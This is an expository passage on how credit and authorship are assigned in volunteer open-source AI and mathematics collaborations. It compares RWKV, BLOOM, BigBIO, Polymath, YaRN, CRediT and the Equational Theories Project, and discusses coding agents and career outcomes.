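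Sharing ideas openly is a worse deal for a student whose only good idea of the year appears in someone else's paper, because the student loses a publication under a policy the group chose. That loss might matter a great deal to a newcomer hoping to enter the field, though a volunteer with a secure job may not care. EleutherAI could reasonably warn newcomers of this risk before they post an idea, and projects could offer them a place to write it up quickly.

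Someone can still take an idea from a closed workspace. Fewer people can read it there, but if one of them takes it, few outsiders can confirm where it came from. On a public server, dozens of people may remember the original discussion, and they are useful witnesses if they are willing to speak up, though a friend's recollection is weaker evidence than a dated page.

### Copying or coincidence?

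Even a complete chat log can only show that a group had an idea before someone else published it, not that the other person read the group's messages. People who read without posting leave no trace that other members can see, and a researcher may hear an idea from a colleague without knowing it came from the server. People can also forget that they read an idea and later think of it as their own.

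Position interpolation is a reassuring case because there is evidence that both sides worked independently. A hobbyist, kaiokendev, and a team at Meta made essentially the same change within weeks of each other, which could easily have led to an accusation of copying. If kaiokendev had mentioned it only in a chat channel, suspicious readers might have assumed that Meta took it. But the Meta team had trained models of up to 65 billion parameters, some on 128 GPUs, and worked out a mathematical explanation, which would have been hard to do in the few days after noticing a blog post. The failed attempts that kaiokendev recorded are equally good evidence that kaiokendev didn't copy Meta, since someone who had copied the answer would have had little reason to go through them. Failed experiments, which papers usually leave out, can therefore help to establish that a discovery was independent.

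It is harder to judge whether Code Llama's developers at Meta got their method from bloc97. They raised RoPE's base to 1 million and called the technique "adjusted base frequency", which Peng and colleagues treat on a conference poster as another name for bloc97's method. Chen and colleagues, also at Meta, had already cited a post from r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit community where bloc97 published, so some people at the company knew about the forum. But other researchers built Code Llama, and a good engineer might try raising the single constant in a well-known formula without any prompting. The different name is consistent with both borrowing and independent discovery.

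The random-rotation posts may raise the same question. *nD-RoPE*, a 2026 ICML paper, also spreads position information more evenly in all directions, and extends the approach to video and three-dimensional scenes. It arranges the directions as a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle generalized to any number of dimensions) rather than by the golden ratio. Similar methods also existed before Xiong's picture. Two groups trying to avoid the same cross-shaped fault will probably both look for directions that don't produce it, so the resemblance alone is poor evidence of copying.

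Suspicion of copying is more reasonable when two works share something arbitrary. If a paper and an earlier chat message shared an unexplained constant, an unusual test and a mistake, coincidence would be hard to believe. A shared general idea is much weaker evidence, especially soon after a new model or paper has prompted hundreds of people to think about the same problem.

Researchers can often give credit without settling who had an idea first. Chen and colleagues called kaiokendev's work concurrent and gave its address, so they didn't need to decide whether kaiokendev had the idea a week earlier or later. Someone who remembers an idea from a Discord channel can name the server, the handle and the date, and ask the person who wrote the message to post a public version. If that person has left, a sentence acknowledging the conversation is still better than no credit. In the invented project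 channel, the newcomer who asked about the restart would then get at least a mention, even though no outsider could open the message.

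## How is authorship decided when many volunteers contribute?

Being listed as an author means that a person contributed substantially to a paper and will answer for it afterward, while an acknowledgment only thanks them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many biomedical journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. AI researchers have looser customs, but they also expect authors to have contributed and to take responsibility.

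Work done in chat fits these conditions badly. In the invented project channel, kelp, who found the restart bug, can easily become an author by helping with the paper. The newcomer whose question led to the discovery may have saved the group weeks of wasted training, but they wrote only one message and may have left the server a year before anyone starts a draft. The group may have only a handle and no way to reach them, so they couldn't approve the final version.

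Open servers also have no staff list to draw authors from. In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that EleutherAI had no formal membership and that anyone who took part could call themselves a member. They considered rewarding good contributions crucial to EleutherAI's future, but did not propose a rule for authorship.

### RWKV, a design by one person and a paper by 35

RWKV is a language-model design that Bo Peng invented and published as open-source code. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. RWKV reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size. The core of it is a weighted average of what the model has read so far:

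wkv_t = [Σ e^(k_i − (t−1−i)w) · v_i + e^(u + k_t) · v_t] / [Σ e^(k_i − (t−1−i)w) + e^(u + k_t)]

Both sums run over the tokens before token t. The information from token i is v_i, and k_i sets its importance. The decay rate w reduces the weight of older tokens, and u adjusts the weight of the current one. If w is 0.69, a token's weight halves with every further token. The model can store the two sums as running totals, which avoids reprocessing earlier tokens.

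*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes six models of up to 14 billion parameters, trained on EleutherAI's Pile dataset with computing from Stability AI. The models performed about as well as transformers of similar size.

RWKV had its own Discord server and close ties to EleutherAI's. The paper has 35 authors, and 11 of them list EleutherAI as an affiliation. Peng, Eric Alcaide and Quentin Anthony share first place, and the others follow in alphabetical order. Two appendices explain what they did, one by task and one by person. The first gives these numbers, with some people counted more than once:

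| Task | Authors listed |
|---|---|
| Organizing the paper and its experiments | 2 |
| Designing and developing the model | 6 |
| Training the models | 1 |
| Analyzing how performance grows with size | 2 |
| Running standard benchmarks | 7 |
| Testing on long texts | 5 |
| Measuring the speed of text generation | 3 |
| Tracing information inside the model | 5 |
| Chat experiments | 7 |
| Ethics and broader impacts | 2 |

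Most of the volunteers therefore tested and described a model that already existed. Peng trained all the models, and the second appendix also credits him with the original idea, code and experiments. Of the 35 personal entries, 23 mention work on the manuscript. For eight of those 23 people, that work was only revision or proofreading, but each also contributed something else, such as part of a figure or an appendix. The shortest entry, for Krishna Sri Ipsit Mantri, is "Figure 12".

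Without the appendices, readers would see Mantri and 31 others in an alphabetical list and couldn't compare their contributions. But the two appendices don't fully match. Three authors are missing from the list of tasks. One of them, Jiaju Lin, ran a benchmark on long texts, but the entry for that work lists Rui-Jie Zhu twice. Xingjian Du's contribution is marked "TBD until 5.31", apparently a deadline that nobody removed. According to the first appendix, all authors helped draft the paper, which resembles the ICMJE's second condition. Yet four personal entries, including Peng's, list no work on text, figures or tables. These small errors suggest that it was hard to keep track of 35 people's work.

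The acknowledgments thank members of the RWKV and EleutherAI Discord servers for their help and for extending RWKV to new uses, but do not name them.

### Who stayed for the next paper

*Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) presented two improved versions of RWKV with a much larger memory. Of its 30 authors, 20 had also been on the first RWKV paper, while 15 people from the first paper were not on this one. Only Peng and Haowen Hou remained of the six people credited with designing the first model.

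The order of the names followed the work people did on each paper rather than their seniority. Daniel Goldstein, who was not an author in 2023, became a joint first author after writing training code and drafting much of the manuscript. Alcaide, who had helped organize the first paper, contributed a figure and revisions to the second and moved to the alphabetical list.

The 2024 appendix describes the contributions of 31 people, one more than the number of authors. The one non-author, Aleksander Szczęsny, ran experiments on four language tasks. Bartłomiej Koptyra and Stanisław Woźniak have similar entries for the same section of the paper, and both are authors. Szczęsny may have done less, declined authorship or been forgotten. The paper doesn't give a rule for authorship, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

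Neither paper's contribution list has an entry for moderating a server or answering users' questions.

### BigScience's long list and its numerical rule

BigScience had far more contributors. Ding and colleagues explain that its organizers modeled it on large collaborations in particle physics, genetics and astronomy, where long author lists are common. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists hundreds of people under ten headings, such as "Dataset", "Engineering" and "Applications". Many people appear more than once, and Stella Biderman appears under six headings.

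The first heading, "Major Contributors", has 35 names. People qualified if they were indispensable to BLOOM or spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. The second condition is easier to meet for somebody whose employer supports the project. An employee of Hugging Face could spend 20% of a forty-hour week, or eight hours, on it at work, but a volunteer with another job would have to find those hours in the evenings. The first condition doesn't depend on hours, but somebody has to judge who was indispensable.

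BLOOM lists organizing as a separate contribution. Eleven people appear under "Organization", and two of them, Mathilde Bras and Younes Belkada, appear under no other heading. They might not have been authors if the paper had counted only experiments and writing.

A long author list is also awkward to cite. BLOOM's title page gives "BigScience Workshop" as the collective author, so *Eagle and Finch* cites the paper as "Workshop et al.", treating "Workshop" as a surname. The first RWKV paper cites it as "Scao et al.", which names an individual contributor, Teven Le Scao, but omits the "Le" from his surname.

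BigScience's biomedical group used a more exact rule for a smaller paper. Volunteers wrote programs that loaded medical datasets in a common format. According to *BigBIO* (2022), anyone who submitted at least three programs that passed the automatic tests and other quality checks became a co-author. Joint first authors had to shape the project intellectually, for example by organizing it or reviewing code, and joint second authors had to contribute significantly beyond writing programs.

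Volunteers can check such a rule themselves, which makes favoritism harder, but it rewards three easy datasets and not two difficult ones. The group partly made up for this with a chart showing how many datasets each author had handled and whether any was especially challenging. It also thanked by name five people who had contributed datasets but were not authors. BLOOM lists all five as authors, under "Applications". They may have done other work for BigScience, but a reader who saw only their publication lists would think they had contributed more to a 176-billion-parameter language model than to a collection of medical datasets.

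Particle physicists had considered a remedy for this problem years earlier. A working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics proposed that each collaboration publish its rules for authorship and offer authorship to everyone who had made a significant contribution (IUPAP, 2008). A web page for each paper could then describe individual work, including computing, calibration and editing. Physicists applying for jobs could list the papers whose pages named them as significant contributors. Such a page would suit a Discord project because it could also credit people who did useful work but don't meet the conditions for authorship.

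### Shared names and screen names

Polymath, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started on his blog in 2009, avoided the question of author order. Volunteers worked on a problem in public comments and published under a shared pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath, whose initials stand for the density Hales–Jewett theorem, for which they had set out to find a new proof. Nobody had to decide whether a clever remark was worth more than a long calculation, and anyone could read the comments to see who had which idea. This may suit a mathematician with a permanent job, but a student would have to send a hiring committee a link to several hundred comments, which the committee might not read.

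A group can also publish under a shared name and list the contributors inside the paper. The mathlib community did this in *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), naming 73 people who had written code for the library or whose names appeared in its files. Such a list is fairly easy to compile from the code history, but it leaves out anyone who spent a year answering beginners' questions without changing a file.

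The second version of the YaRN paper gives the Reddit, GitHub or X handles of three of its four authors in footnotes on the first page, so a reader who knows bloc97 from Reddit can see that this is Bowen Peng. Handles can also be clearer than surnames. Bowen Peng and RWKV's Bo Peng are different people, but the YaRN and RWKV papers are both usually cited as "Peng et al., 2023". Bo Peng's GitHub handle, BlinkDL, is unlikely to be confused with bloc97.

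The footnotes help only people willing to give their legal names. Someone may have a good reason not to, such as an employer who disapproves. Publishing under a handle alone doesn't necessarily make an author less accountable. A person who has used the same handle for five years and still answers messages is easier to question about an error than a former student whose university email address no longer works. But readers can't check whether an unidentified author has a financial interest in the result or is also listed under another name.

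EleutherAI already allows handles on less formal pages. It lists one of the six organizers of its 2026 Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) only as genetyx8.

### Roles, maintainers and the person who asked the question

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) gives journals a standard list of 14 roles, including conceptualization, software, validation, visualization, project administration and two kinds of writing. Because many papers use the same list, researchers can compare contributions across papers. For example, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) collected contribution statements from 137,120 papers and converted them to the 14 roles.

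CRediT can record maintenance work that an ordinary author list does not show, but it does not determine who deserves to be an author. *Beyond authorship* (2025) looked for inappropriate authorship in the journal *PLOS ONE* by separating the roles that are enough for authorship on their own from those that are not. The ICMJE does not accept general administrative support alone as grounds for authorship, so someone who only ran the server would normally be acknowledged rather than listed as an author, however much time it took.

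Maintainers did much more than routine administration in the Equational Theories Project, which volunteers coordinated in the Lean community's Zulip chat. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe how they determined whether each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws implied each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers usually discussed an idea in chat, claimed a task on GitHub and submitted a proof, which the Lean program checked.

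More than fifty people contributed, and 34 became authors. A companion document lists their CRediT roles. Bolan and colleagues point out that mathematicians normally share responsibility for a whole paper, which is hard when dozens of contributors have never met. Lean solved part of the problem by checking the proofs, so nobody had to trust a stranger's. But it could not check whether people had stated a theorem correctly, or whether the scripts around the proofs worked.

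Maintainers had to check those things, and they also welcomed newcomers, assigned tasks, repaired automation, helped people who were stuck and recorded progress. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior researchers of a large laboratory, and say they may have little time left to work on technical details themselves. A rule that counted proofs would give maintainers little credit for this work, although by the usual standards of a laboratory they would be among the most important authors.

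People who make tools for many projects may be cited rather than listed as authors. The project used blueprint software by Patrick Massot and others to connect informal explanations with Lean code. Massot is not an author, but the paper names him and cites the tool. This seems fair, since he could hardly take responsibility for every project that uses it, but toolmakers get credit this way only if their tool has something to cite and users remember to cite it.

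It is harder to credit someone for a good question. A question on MathOverflow inspired the project's goal, and the paper gives the question's title and date, July 17, 2023, but not the name of the person who asked it. The paper does thank Stanley Burris by name, both in the acknowledgments and in a footnote directly below the remark that his comments improved. A one-sentence footnote like this would also work for the newcomer who asked about the restart, if someone wrote down the handle at the time.

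| Approach | Main advantage | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV's personal entries | Readers can tell the inventor from a proofreader | Helpers on Discord, whom the paper thanks only as a group |
| BLOOM's headings | Organizers are authors | People who did a lot in their spare time but less than 20% |
| BigBIO's three datasets | Volunteers can check the rule | Anyone who finished two difficult datasets |
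| Polymath's shared name | No arguments about order | Students who need a publication in their own name |
| YaRN's footnotes | Readers can connect posts with people | Those who won't reveal a legal name |
| CRediT's roles | Papers become comparable | The person who asked the decisive question |

*A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022) argues that giving authorship for minimal work devalues the authors in the middle of the list who did a great deal. It also warns that authorship discussions tend to disadvantage people from underrepresented groups. On a volunteer server, where there may be no supervisor to appeal to, a newcomer who is too polite to ask for authorship can easily lose out. Project leaders could prevent some of this by posting the rule for authorship in the channel before work begins.

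### When a volunteer uses AI

The ICMJE's 2025 recommendations, like earlier editions, say that AI systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility. People must disclose their use of AI and answer for what it produced. A volunteer can therefore submit model-written code but is responsible for any errors in it. Many software projects also require contributors to understand such code before they submit it.

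AI makes contributions harder to compare. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) analyzed 117,211 papers from *PLOS ONE*, whose contribution statements record whether each author took part in a task but not how much time or effort it took. One person listed under "software" might have spent a month on it and another an afternoon. According to the study, language models may reduce the effort a task takes without changing who gets credit for it.

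Coding agents are a particular problem for rules like BigBIO's, which grant authorship for a set number of accepted submissions. In 2022, writing three dataset programs was reasonable evidence of effort. With a coding agent, a volunteer might now produce thirty in a day, and maintainers would have to check them all. The volunteer would earn authorship, while the reviewers would get nothing extra even though reviewing had become the scarcer work. Projects could respond by counting careful reviews as well, or by asking contributors to explain their own submissions.

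Studies of contribution statements are little help with the largest volunteer papers. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* excluded papers with more than 100 contributors, which would rule out BLOOM. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* excluded papers with more than 20 authors from its analysis of researchers' careers because individual contributions were hard to interpret. This cutoff would rule out both RWKV papers.

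### Does credit lead to a job?

SOAR promises that participants will be "credited on work that may result in publication" but leaves the details to each project. One 2026 project, on whether AI agents follow the rules they claim to follow, offered co-authorship to "substantial contributors" without defining the term. Most of the other projects listed possible papers or blog posts but didn't mention authorship.

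The three papers from 2026 suggest that mentors interpreted the promise differently. The AstroBridge paper, about astronomical data, has 14 authors, and none of the five advertised mentors is among the first six. On a paper about prompts that steer a model's training, the mentor, Avyukth Nilajagi, is listed first. This may be fair, since he was continuing work he had begun in SPAR's spring program.

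There is little evidence that such credit helps people's careers. EleutherAI's SOAR page quotes five grateful former participants, but only the one who joined MATS mentions a later position. The YaRN paper listed Enrico Shippole in 2023 with two handles and no institution, and by 2026 he was leading a SOAR project for Teraflop AI. Authorship may have helped him, but the skills that earned it may have helped too. It is also hard to tell whether authorship helped the EleutherAI volunteers whom OpenAI and Stability AI hired in 2022, since those companies could see the volunteers' code and models without reading an author list.

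A better test would use a threshold like BigBIO's. People who contributed two datasets had probably done nearly as much as those who contributed three, but only the second group became authors, so a researcher could compare what the two groups were doing a few years later. BigBIO itself is too small for this, and the five people it thanked became BLOOM authors anyway, but the comparison could work with several larger projects that had a similar threshold.
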